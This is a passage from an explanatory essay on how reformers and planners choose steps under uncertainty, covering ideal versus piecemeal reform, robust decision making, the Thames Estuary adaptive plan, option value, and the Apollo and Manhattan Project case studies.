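| One firm, pollution charge | 25 | 938 |
| Competing firms, pollution charge | 50 | 1,250 |

Today the factory charges a high price, which holds down sales and therefore pollution. Competition alone would double both sales and pollution, while a pollution charge alone would raise a price that is already too high. Each reform copies a feature of the ideal, but either one on its own would leave the town worse off.

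A problem-solver who considers one reform at a time would leave the factory alone, at 96 percent of the ideal. An ideal theorist might introduce the charge first and the competition later. This loses about 262 units for each year between the two reforms and gains 50 units a year once both are in place, so each year of transition takes more than five years to make up.

Barrett suggests that generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but that immigration might overwhelm the programmes if the country adopted both. The order matters too. Some evidence suggests that immigration reduces public support for welfare, so a country that opened its borders first might find it harder to fund the programmes later. A reform can also create interest groups that prevent further change or, like the prohibition of alcohol, provoke a backlash. Barrett therefore agrees with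 ideal theorists that solving problems one at a time is not enough. But he thinks this complexity also makes it impossible to identify the ideal, or to track progress towards it, with enough confidence to justify pursuing it.

### Gaus's choice

The philosopher Gerald Gaus makes a similar argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He holds that we have far better information about how just our society would be after modest changes than about "far-flung social worlds". He calls this the Neighbourhood Constraint. Reformers therefore often face what he calls The Choice, between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal.

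In a later reply to his critics, Gaus illustrates this with a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies; with ten areas there would be 59,049. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets handle the rest, and a democratic socialist rates this society at 50. In this person's ideal, rated at 100, people would vote on everything except private goods.

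Letting people vote on public goods would bring the society closer to the ideal of democratic socialism. But if incomes remained unequal, the rich might control the vote, and the rating would fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the rating to 60 by spreading wealth, but it would also create a powerful class of officials, which Gaus counts as a step away from the ideal.

Suppose that the socialist's step down to 40 either leads to the ideal or leaves society at 40, and that the step up to 60 is permanent. Then the step down has the higher expected value only if the chance of reaching the ideal is above one third. If the ideal would be worth only 70, the chance must be above two thirds. Both thresholds would be higher if we counted the years spent at 40 on the way to the ideal.

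Gaus doubts that anyone can know what the ideal would be worth. Social scientists have studied markets in private goods for a long time, but nobody has seen most of the 81 combinations in practice. He thinks reformers who got close to the ideal would almost certainly re-evaluate it, and might find that they had already passed something better.

Neufeld and Watson object that this is very abstract. They found few historical examples of The Choice in Gaus's book beyond 20th-century communist movements, and they ask for a case in which moving from a present-day welfare state towards Rawls's ideal would mean giving up a large improvement nearby. They also argue that local reform leads people to ideals. Citizens who propose a law have to describe the society it would create, and after enough proposals they will have a picture of a just society, based on what they already know.

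Their request for cases is fair. Gaus does cite evidence that institutions interact, from Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, whose fieldwork led them to stress how strongly rules depend on one another. But he derives The Choice from a model, and the fieldwork doesn't show how often reformers face it. Neufeld and Watson's account of how ideals arise is plausible and partly answers the complaint that ideals come from nowhere, but it doesn't remove The Choice. People who reached their ideal through local reforms can still find, like the town with the factory, that the next step towards it makes things worse.

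### A simulation of both strategies

How much do people lose by getting stuck on a lower peak, and how much do they sacrifice on the way to the highest one? Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, used a computer simulation to estimate both. (David Wiens also wrote the paper on the mountain metaphor.)

They represented 1,089 possible societies as the squares of a 33 by 33 grid. Neighbouring squares differ slightly in one or both of two respects, for example how widely people share political power and how far the state controls the economy. A program gave each square a value by placing between 1 and 19 peaks at random, making one the highest, and letting values change gradually from square to square. The highest peak is the ideal. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so an agent that leaves on the west side reappears on the east.

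Each simulated agent starts on a random square and moves one square at a time, in any of eight directions. Hankins and colleagues compared two main strategies.

- *Problem-solvers* move to the best of the eight neighbouring squares and stop when none is better than their own.
- *Ideal-seekers* pick out the three neighbouring squares closest to the ideal, move to the best of those three, and stop when they reach the ideal.

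The ideal-seekers' rule is a compromise between surveying every route to the ideal and always taking the most direct step. Hankins and colleagues think surveying every route is unrealistic, since even this small grid offers hundreds of millions of routes from most squares. But agents that always took the most direct step couldn't avoid a bad square they saw ahead. A third group of agents moved at random and did worse than the other two groups on every measure.

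The researchers generated 500 landscapes for each number of peaks and released 250 agents of each kind in each landscape, which gave 1.25 million journeys per strategy. In another experiment, they removed between 3 and 39 percent of the squares to represent societies that cannot exist in practice. Ideal-seekers still counted the missing squares when picking the three closest to the ideal, so they got stuck when all three were missing.

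| Result | Ideal-seekers, no squares missing | Problem-solvers, no squares missing | Ideal-seekers, some missing | Problem-solvers, some missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal | 100% | 35% | 67% | 31% |
| Average value where they stopped (ideal = 100) | 100 | 73 | 79 | 70 |
| Average value where those who failed stopped | – | 58 | 37 | 56 |
| Steps that led downwards | 17% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
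| Part of the journey spent below the starting value | 12% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Stopped below the starting value | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When no squares were missing, ideal-seekers always reached the ideal, but conditions sometimes got worse on the way. If each step takes a generation, as people in this debate often assume, about one generation in six would live through a decline, and one in eight would be worse off than the people who set out. The shortest route to the ideal averages 11 steps, so the journey would take about three centuries.

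Problem-solvers were designed never to go down. With one peak, only 54 percent reached the ideal, because the landscapes include flat stretches where no neighbouring square is better. With nine or more peaks, 29 percent reached it. Those landscapes also had more good places to stop, so the average stopping value rose from 59 with one peak to about 78.

Hankins and colleagues were surprised that the average value along the way was nearly the same for both strategies. But that average only covers the path up to the point where the agent stops. A society that settles on a lower peak stays there, so the longer people live with the result, the better ideal-seeking looks in this experiment.

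Missing squares reduced the ideal-seekers' success rate more than the problem-solvers'. The share of ideal-seekers who arrived was 98 percent with 6 percent of squares missing, 77 percent with 18 percent missing, and 39 percent with about a third missing. The share of problem-solvers who arrived fell from 32 percent with 3 percent of squares missing to 18 percent with 39 percent missing.

Ideal-seekers who failed also did worse, stopping at an average value of 37, against 56 for problem-solvers who failed. In a sample of 100 ideal-seekers drawn by Hankins and colleagues, 78 reached the ideal, but 32 of those 78 took about a third of their steps downwards and spent about a third of the journey below their starting value. Roughly, ideal-seekers had a 40 percent chance of reaching the ideal with only occasional losses, a 26 percent chance of reaching it after long and substantial losses, and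 a 1 in 3 chance of never reaching it. Problem-solvers had a 1 in 3 chance of reaching it without any loss and a 2 in 3 chance of stopping about halfway up.

The ideal-seekers still have a higher average stopping value, at 79 compared with 70 for the problem-solvers. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding bad results might prefer the problem-solvers' odds, and Hankins and colleagues leave that judgment to the reader.

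All of these results assume that the agents know exactly where the ideal is and that it never moves. Gaus denies both. Agents started at an average value of about 24, so a randomly chosen society is worth about that much. Suppose ideal-seekers are sometimes wrong about where the ideal is, and then end up somewhere no better than a random square. By a rough calculation, problem-solvers have the higher average if this happens more than about 36 percent of the time with no squares missing, or more than about 16 percent with some missing. A real mistaken ideal would probably be better than a random society, which would raise both thresholds. Even so, the 9-point lead is small given Gaus's doubts about distant arrangements.

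Both kinds of agent are also cruder than real reformers. An ideal-seeker could walk around an obstacle, and a problem-solver could explore a little on flat ground. Hankins and colleagues hesitated to allow the detour because an agent that keeps turning sideways is hard to describe as oriented towards the ideal. That is a reason to be careful with the label, but a real government would take the detour.

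### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

The simulated ideal-seekers got stuck because they considered only squares that brought them closer to the ideal. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied the same problem in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated wheeled robots in a maze. Over many generations, they copied and slightly altered the most successful of the programs that steered the robots. In some runs, success meant finishing close to the exit. In others, it meant finishing far from where earlier robots had finished, whether or not that was near the exit. Lehman and Stanley call this second method *novelty search*.

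In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search produced a robot that got out of a hard maze with dead ends close to the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit did so in 3 of 40. It kept favouring robots that drove into the dead ends, because the route out first led away from the exit. Novelty search favoured those robots only until the dead ends were familiar, then rewarded robots that went elsewhere.

The advantage depended on the maze's outer wall. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of it, so that robots could wander into open space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 40 runs and the direct method in 2, which is not a significant difference. A closed maze has a limited number of places to finish, so a search that keeps looking for new ones will eventually find the exit, but in open space it can keep finding new places without ever reaching the exit.

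Each run could also test up to 250,000 robots without harming anyone, whereas a country has only one society to experiment on, and its people have to live through the failures. The closest practical equivalent is many small trials in different places, though far fewer than 250,000. The experiment does give a good reason not to measure progress by how much the present resembles the goal. But reformers using novelty search alone would have no way to judge which of the new arrangements they find are good.

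### Heading for a peak that everyone can see

Gaus assumes that nearby changes are easier to judge than distant ones. Moorhouse, in *Moral mountaineering*, describes the opposite case. Investment in clean energy has obvious benefits, but it might also let politicians put off larger reforms, and efficiency improvements sometimes increase total energy use. Someone who tries to add up these effects may be unable to say whether the investment helps or harms, which is the kind of cluelessness Greaves describes. Yet nearly everyone wants to live in a world with abundant clean energy. Moorhouse compares people in this position to hikers in the dark who cannot tell which way the ground slopes but can all see a lit peak in the distance. He thinks the hikers should walk towards the peak.

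Moorhouse argues that a shared destination also helps people cooperate. People who quarrel over how to divide a fixed income may all prefer a future in which everyone is much richer.

Moorhouse and Gaus can both be right, because they have different goals in mind. Gaus doubts that anyone can evaluate a complete set of institutions from far away. Moorhouse's goals are single features of a better world, such as cheap clean energy, which are much easier to recognise as good. But the factory example shows that copying one feature of an ideal, in that case competition, can backfire.

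Moorhouse partly answers this by recommending projects that are "constructive", meaning they add something later work can build on. People building a house put in the parts the finished house must have, in an order that works, even when a step doesn't make the site look more like a house. A cheaper battery is constructive because it will still exist after the next election, and engineers can use it to design a better one.

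This standard supports his clean energy example better than his example of whether to stop buying tuna. Catching tuna changes the numbers of the smaller fish that tuna eat, so Moorhouse can't work out whether a boycott reduces suffering. He reasons that nobody would eat tuna in the world he wants, so he should head in that direction. But giving up tuna now mostly imitates that world, while developing a cheap substitute would help bring it about.

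Moorhouse acknowledges that a metaphor and a rule of thumb cannot solve the problem of unforeseen consequences, and that the fastest route to a goal sometimes leads away from it. His method is most useful when a project's lasting contribution outweighs the doubt about its side effects, which seems likely for clean energy.

### Becoming better at improving

Barrett and William MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Greaves, each look for a position between the two camps. Both want people to prepare for a better future without having to describe it in full.

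Barrett recommends making institutions more "progressive", by which he means "better at getting better". A progressive set of institutions can try many promising solutions as problems arise, keep the ones that work, drop the ones that don't, and help people learn from both. Reformers would still solve problems, but would treat each solution as a hypothesis to test.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, rejects utopian plans because each generation's ideal society has looked terrible to later ones. He also thinks the piecemeal approach that Popper recommended will not be enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will have to choose between them. They might have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to improve security and cooperation.

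MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still get a good education, and lost travellers can head for high ground to look around. He suggests that nearly any society would benefit from material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help people choose well later, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win.

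One reader asked when this advice would differ from that of a problem-solver, who would also want peace and prosperity. One such case is the decision about how fast to develop AI, because a problem-solver might take the medical benefits now. Another reader asked why people who have described utopia so badly should describe viatopia any better. One possible answer from the list is that we have much more evidence that war is harmful than about the best way to organise a whole society. This answer works less well for the goal that better arguments should win, because, as a third reader pointed out, people disagree about which arguments are better.

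MacAskill's formal definition is harder to apply. He counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, one so good that, judged from today, only 1 in 10,000 possible outcomes would be better. To check this, someone would have to estimate the value of the entire future, which viatopia was supposed to avoid. The definition also allows more risk than his list. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of dying out would qualify.

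Reformers can check Barrett's standard sooner, by asking whether a government now spots and corrects its mistakes faster than it did ten years ago. But changing how a country makes decisions is itself a reform, so by Barrett's own argument its effects are hard to predict. A government that learns quickly also needs a good standard for success, or it may learn to do the wrong things more efficiently. Some mistakes can't be undone, and MacAskill's emphasis on avoiding catastrophe covers those better. However, he also wants stable institutions that are hard to overturn, which conflicts with keeping many futures possible, especially if the founders have made a mistake.

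Better institutions can also change which steps are available. In the town with the polluting factory, each reform was harmful on its own, so anyone limited to one reform at a time had to either change nothing or accept a loss. A council that could introduce competition and the pollution charge together would go straight from 1,200 to 1,250.

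## How do planners choose a first step when forecasts fail?

The council could pick the right package of reforms because somebody had worked out the net benefit of each, but planners who look decades ahead rarely have figures they can trust. Even short forecasts miss more often than forecasters expect. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), reports that when economists forecast American growth a year ahead, the true figure fell outside their range in 6 of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010. The range was meant to contain it nine times in ten.

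Planners who expect their forecasts to be wrong can look for a first step that would still make sense in many possible futures, instead of trying to predict which one will happen. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes this as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove it first.

### Why agreeing on a forecast is so hard

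Kalra and colleagues illustrate the problem with a proposal to protect New Orleans against the strongest class of hurricane. Engineers put the cost at about $20 billion. If such a storm hits once in 500 years and does $25 billion of harm, the protection is worth $6 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent and $1.3 billion at 7 percent, so the city should not build it. But climate change and sinking land might make such floods five times as likely by the end of the century, and the full harm from a flood might be nearer $60 billion, which would make the protection worth $46 billion at 3 percent. Side effects, such as drawing more people into the protected area, could halve or double these values, so the estimates range from $0.6 billion to $92 billion.

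Supporters and opponents of a plan can each choose defensible assumptions that give the answer they already wanted. Kalra and colleagues warn that seeking agreement on assumptions first tends to end in deadlock, or in a "brittle" decision that is best under one set of assumptions and disastrous under others. They would first test the options under many assumptions, and seek agreement only on what to do. Two people who disagree about how often storms will occur may still accept the same plan if it works tolerably well under both views.

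### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* to organise this kind of test. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards, starting with a plan and then looking for the futures in which it would fail.

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, list what they are unsure about, and put forward a plan, often the one they already have.
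2. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. The planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions, test it again, and compare what each version gains with what it demands.

They repeat the cycle until they settle on a *robust strategy*, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. They use the model differently from economists who price carbon with it. They treat each run only as a calculation of what would follow from one set of assumptions, not as a forecast.

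The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California, tried the method in 2007. Under its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent by 2030, but the plan did not account for climate change. RAND's analysts tested the plan in 200 cases that differed in climate, the agency's success at recycling, the cost of imported water, and other factors. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

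The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. It failed only when three of the six uncertain factors occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the share of rain that soaked into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Knowing which combination to worry about, the managers could ask what to do at once and what to put off.

| Plan | Failures in 200 cases |
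|---|---|
| 2005 plan as written | about 120 |
| Same first steps, with a check every five years and corrections if needed | about 30 |
| The plan the agency chose: checks, more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |
| 2005 plan with every early improvement, but no checks | almost none |

The largest gain came from the second plan, which kept the same first steps but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a preset limit. A first step therefore does not have to suit every future if people can correct course later. The managers passed over the plan that failed least, because it was the hardest to carry out. RAND's analysts had no good cost figures for the improvements and ranked the plans by difficulty, so this choice rested on judgment.

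These numbers come from a model in which managers always notice the gap and respond, but a real agency may have to wait for money or permits. The 120 failures in 200 cases also do not mean a 60 percent chance of failure, because the cases cover a range of assumptions without measuring how likely each one is. RAND reports that the exercise helped the agency win support even from customers who doubted climate change, but RAND is describing its own method. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists a fuller evaluation of the method's effectiveness as work still to be done.

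### Adaptive pathways

The five-yearly check makes the water plan an *adaptive plan*, which sets the first steps and the signs that will trigger later ones. Helgeson describes a proposed adaptive plan for Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. If emissions from aircraft using the airport rose by more than 10 percent, the airport would raise landing fees for the dirtier planes. This trigger resembles the novelist's stopping rule, except that it starts a new step.

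Planners who use *adaptive pathways* draw the possible actions as a map. For each action, they mark the point at which it stops working and the other actions still available from there. The trigger for starting the next action has to come before that point, because the action takes time. Suppose a sea wall can protect against 40 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, it will rise 12 centimetres during the work, so the work must start when the rise reaches 28 centimetres. At 8 millimetres a year, the work must start at 16 centimetres. Planners therefore have to monitor the speed of the rise as well as its height.

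The best-known example is the plan for the Thames Estuary, first published as the *TE2100 Plan* (2012) by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. London depends on walls and embankments along the river and on the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates in the east of the city that the agency closes when it expects a dangerously high tide. Kalra and colleagues recount that the planners first compared packages of measures under the sea-level rise they thought most likely. They then repeated the comparison under other scenarios to find the point at which a different package became the better choice.

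The table follows the timetable in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Defence | Year by which it needs an upgrade | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | Raise by about 30 to 60 cm |
| Walls upstream of the barrier | 2050 | Raise some by about 50 cm |
| The present Thames Barrier | 2070 | Have one of seven options working |
| Walls downstream, second stage | 2070 | Raise by a further 100 to 150 cm |
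| Walls upstream, second stage | 2090 | Raise some by a further 50 cm |
| Any barrier with one set of gates | 2120 | Add a second set of gates, and locks for ships |

Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) groups the options for the barrier into four types: improve the present one, improve it and add land that can hold flood water, build a new one, or build one with locks. The required heights stay the same whatever happens to the climate, but the estimated years when the water will make each height necessary can change.

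The Environment Agency checks indicators every five years, including the number of homes, the condition of the defences and the rate of sea-level rise, and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, described in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency recalculated costs and benefits, the options came out much closer together, so it reconsidered all of them. Committing to either favourite in 2012 would have ruled out alternatives that now look about as good.

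In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The same month, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary, attributes this to wear. The gates have closed more than 220 times since 1983, including 50 times in 2013 and 2014, and frequent use has hindered proper repairs. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* counts only four closures in the 1980s and 35 in the 1990s. Officials expect 50 a year by 2035, about the most the barrier can take while leaving engineers time to maintain it.

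The agency's published timetable, last updated in December 2025, still gives 2070. It allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. On that schedule, a barrier that has to work by 2050 or 2060 needs a decision by 2020 or 2030. If the officials are right, planners who have watched the river carefully for 14 years may still be late. Monitoring helps only if a warning sign appears early enough to finish the remaining work, so a plan with a 30-year step needs a sign 30 years ahead. Monitoring can't prompt action before a disaster that gives no warning.

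The Environment Agency can still gain some time by no longer closing the barrier for smaller river floods. It intends to do this from 2035, after arranging other protection for the west London districts that rely on those closures, according to its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*.

### Backcasting from the desired end

Unlike a pathway map, which runs forwards from the defences that exist now, *backcasting* starts from the goal. Planners describe the end state they want, ask what would have to be in place just before it, and repeat the question until they reach something they can do today. John Robinson proposed the name in his 1982 article *Energy Backcasting*.

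The Thames timetable also contains a backcast. The chosen option must work by 2070, so the agency counts back from that date, as in the example of Ana's passport. It wants the land ready by 2050, a choice by 2040, and a review of the options by 2030, along with a plan for how, when and where to secure the land. Backcasting is useful when a goal requires a break with present trends, because a forecast that extends those trends will not reach the goal and so cannot show what would have to change.

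When there are several possible paths to a goal, planners can work backward along each and look for shared steps. Suppose a government wants to eliminate a disease but has not chosen among a vaccine, insect control and a drug. All three require a survey of where people catch the disease. The vaccine also requires cold storage and nurses, insect control requires insecticide and spraying teams, and the drug requires a laboratory and nurses. The government can begin the survey now, and perhaps train nurses, while putting off the cold storage and spraying teams.

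But a step that every path needs may still be a waste if none of the paths works. The survey cures nobody by itself, so the government must still judge that at least one path has a reasonable chance of working. Backcasting also takes the end state as given. If planners have misjudged how much that end state would be worth, as Gaus fears they will, they can plan efficiently for the wrong goal.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

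*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a town can build a sea barrier for 100 units. The barrier has a 0.5 probability of preventing 180 units of damage, if the sea rises a lot, and otherwise prevents none. Building now is worth 0.5 × 180 − 100 = −10, so the town would do better never to build. If it can instead pay 10 to wait and learn how far the sea will rise, it will build only if the barrier is worthwhile. The option value is then 0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40, or 30 after the cost of waiting.

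| Chance that the sea rises a lot | Build now | Wait, then decide | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −82 | −2 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 44 | 54 | 0 |
| 95% | 71 | 66 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice if the chance is between 12.5 and 90 percent. Kalra and colleagues object that "real options" analysis, the formal version of this calculation, still requires people to agree on probabilities, and so can end in deadlock, as other forecasts can. The objection is fair when the best choice changes within the range of probabilities people dispute. In this example, someone who puts the chance at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 85 percent can both agree to wait.

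Waiting loses its advantage in three circumstances. One is when delay is costly. If waiting costs more than 40 units, the town should give up on the barrier, and if a late barrier prevents only 120 units of damage, waiting to build it is worth nothing. Delay is costly with greenhouse gases, for example, because they accumulate while governments wait to see how bad the warming will be.

Waiting can also be a poor choice if the town learns too little from it. Suppose the waiting period produces a study that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the sea rises a lot. If the study predicts a large rise, building is worth 0.8 × 180 − 100, or 44. The study predicts a large rise half the time, so waiting is worth 22 − 10, or 12. If the study is right only 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth −6, and if the town learns nothing, it loses the 10 that waiting costs. The study has to be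 right more than two-thirds of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.

The chance to build can also disappear. If there is an even chance that houses will cover the only suitable site while the town waits, waiting is worth 10 instead of 30, so the town should pay up to 20 to reserve the site. The Environment Agency faces this risk on the Thames, where demand for land is very high. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for all its options, and it has marked out areas of interest of 4 and 7 square kilometres for a new barrier. Keeping seven options open costs more than keeping two, and at some point the extra options cost more than they are worth.

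Small projects can also create options. Kalra and colleagues cite a study of Campeche, Mexico, which found that a high sea wall would not pay for itself for several decades. Planting mangroves would protect the coast in the meantime, so the city could put off the wall until it needed one. Governments can also create options by funding several technologies at once.

### Choosing what is good enough in most futures

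Stress tests and pathway maps show planners how each strategy might fail, but planners still have to choose one. Helgeson observes that many of the applied methods lack a clear rule for choosing the best act. One candidate rule is *robust satisficing*. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" to mean accepting an option that is good enough. A robust satisficer chooses the option that is good enough across the widest range of plausible futures.

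Suppose a town is comparing two water plans across ten futures, and a score of 60 or more means nobody's taps run dry. Plan X scores 65 in every future. Plan Y scores 90 in six futures and 30 in the other four. Someone who gave each future the same probability and maximised expected value would choose Y, because its expected score is 66 and X's is 65. A robust satisficer would choose X, because it is good enough in all ten futures, while Y is good enough in only six.

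Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) give this rule a qualified defence in *Tough Enough?*, partly by drawing on the theory of voting. Under approval voting, people mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. A planner can likewise treat each future as a ballot and mark the plans that would be good enough in it. The planner then doesn't have to decide how a large gain in one future compares with a small loss in another, which people find hard to agree on under deep uncertainty.

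They also discuss two challenges. The first is that the rule may be appealing because of probabilities that its users say they don't have. Counting futures looks much like treating them as equally likely. If the four futures in which Plan Y fails had a combined probability of 1 percent, hardly anyone would choose X. When planners say that a strategy works in most futures, it is hard not to take them to mean that it will probably work.

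Planners can sometimes avoid this without using probabilities. If one plan fails only in futures where another also fails, the first is at least as likely to succeed, however likely each future is. If the 30 cases that defeat the water agency's revised plan are all among the 120 that defeat the original, the agency can prefer the revision without counting cases.

In other cases, planners can wait until the end to consider probabilities, then ask which ones would change the decision. RAND did this in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Of 17 uncertain quantities, two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in damage, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for anyway. Two government agencies had assumed that this share would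 be zero and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues point out that almost any other share would have reversed that conclusion. Members of Congress could then debate this assumption, which they knew something about, and they renewed the law.

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough. Suppose Plan X scores 65 in all ten futures, while Plan Z scores 90 in nine and 59 in the tenth. The rule prefers X because Z falls below 60 in one future, even though Z is 25 points better in nine futures and only 6 points worse in one. That is reasonable if something drastic happens below 60, such as taps running dry. If 60 is only a convenient target, the rule gives far too much weight to a 1-point shortfall. A planner can test how much the choice depends on the threshold by moving it. At 55, both plans pass in every future,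 and Z is plainly better.

A harder objection to answer is that choosing which futures to test is also a judgment. Suppose one plan works if rainfall falls by less than 10 percent, and another works only if it falls by more than 5 percent. If analysts test every change from no fall to a fall of 20 percent, the first plan works in half of the range and the second in three quarters. If they test changes from a 10 percent fall to a 10 percent rise, the first plan works throughout and the second in only a quarter. Which plan is more robust therefore depends on the range tested. Helgeson notes that experts set the limits for each factor, and that a factor with wider limits tends to look more important to the result.

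The starting plan also affects the results, because analysts look for the conditions in which that plan fails and describe the future in those terms. They usually address this by repeating the analysis with each rival plan as the starting point. The descriptions of the future are also simplified. In a study of California water demand that Helgeson discusses, analysts summarized the dangers to one strategy in two scenarios. A quarter of the strategy's failures fell outside both scenarios, and the strategy failed in only a little over 60 percent of the cases inside them.

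A range of possible futures cannot include developments that nobody has thought of. In the 1970s, forecasters projected American energy use to 2000 based on a century in which it had risen in step with national income. Their projections allowed for some uncertainty, but nearly all were far too high because the forecasters did not foresee how much energy people would learn to save after the oil shock of 1973. Testing a power-station programme against every projection in that range would not have exposed the error. Checking demand every five years would have shown planners that it was falling short of the projections, even if they did not know why.

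## What happened when governments committed to goals before they knew how?

Engineers on the Thames already know how to build a flood barrier, but governments have sometimes promised things that nobody had ever done. The Moon landing and the atomic bomb, which politicians still cite as proof that determination is enough, look less convincing beside the American campaign against cancer, which its backers modelled on them, and current targets for greenhouse gas emissions.

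### The Moon landing

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. The country had by then made one crewed spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes and did not reach orbit.

Engineers could already work out the orbits from Newton's laws, though, and an American company had been developing a suitably large engine, the F-1, since 1959. A committee at NASA, the American space agency, had concluded in February 1961 that a Moon landing needed no invention or breakthrough. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told the White House that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people before the Soviet Union did. He reasoned that a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so they too would have to start almost from the beginning.

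When Kennedy gave his speech, NASA did not know which route to take to the Moon. A single enormous rocket could send a ship that landed whole and flew home. Smaller rockets could launch the parts separately, for assembly in orbit around the Earth. Or one craft could wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back to it. This last method, lunar-orbit rendezvous, needed much less weight because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home stayed in orbit. Most of NASA's engineers disliked it at first, since a failed meeting would strand the crew some 380,000 kilometres from home. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, bypassed his superiors to argue for it, and NASA announced that it had chosen this method in July 1962, more than 13 months after the speech.

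Kennedy's plan left the route open, which is the kind of gap that Bratman allows. Whichever route NASA chose, it would need the F-1 engine, a capsule that could survive the return from the Moon, and astronauts who could live in space for a week or more, so it could start on all of these at once.

Later steps tested the doubtful parts one at a time. Astronauts practised bringing spacecraft together and docking them in Earth orbit in 1965 and 1966. A robot lander showed in 1966 that the Moon's surface would bear a spacecraft, which a few scientists had doubted. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test on the ground, and NASA redesigned the capsule. Four crewed flights then tested more and more of the journey before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

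Armstrong later said he had put Apollo 11's chance of landing at about half. NASA could have tried twice more in 1969. If each of the three attempts had an even chance, and a failure did not delay the next attempt or change its odds, the chance of at least one landing by the deadline was 87.5 percent. The programme cost about $25 billion. By several accounts, NASA's administrator, James Webb, had roughly doubled his engineers' estimate before giving the White House a figure of $20 billion, so his correction for the planning fallacy was too small.

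The Soviet Union approved its own Moon landing in 1964. It had the same knowledge of physics as the United States and had put the first person in orbit, but its Moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972.

### The atomic bomb

The makers of the atomic bomb knew less when they began. Physicists had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. By 1942 they were fairly sure that a bomb was possible, but they had almost none of the material to make one. One possible material was uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. The other was plutonium, which they would have to make in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built a working one.

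In May 1942 the leaders of the American atomic bomb programme compared five ways of producing bomb material. Three separated uranium isotopes, using centrifuges, magnets or a fine barrier through which gas was forced, and two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The leaders could not tell which would be fastest, so they recommended pursuing all five, at a cost of about $500 million. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the plan in June, nearly six months before a team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

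*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses the Manhattan Project as a case study. Lenfle explains that managers facing uncertainties they cannot foresee can learn by trial and error or develop several solutions at the same time.

The Manhattan Project's managers dropped the centrifuge method late in 1942. In 1944 they added a method they had earlier passed over, which used heat to enrich uranium. By 1945 they had linked the formerly competing methods in a chain, so that the heat plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gas plant enriched it further, and the magnets finished it.

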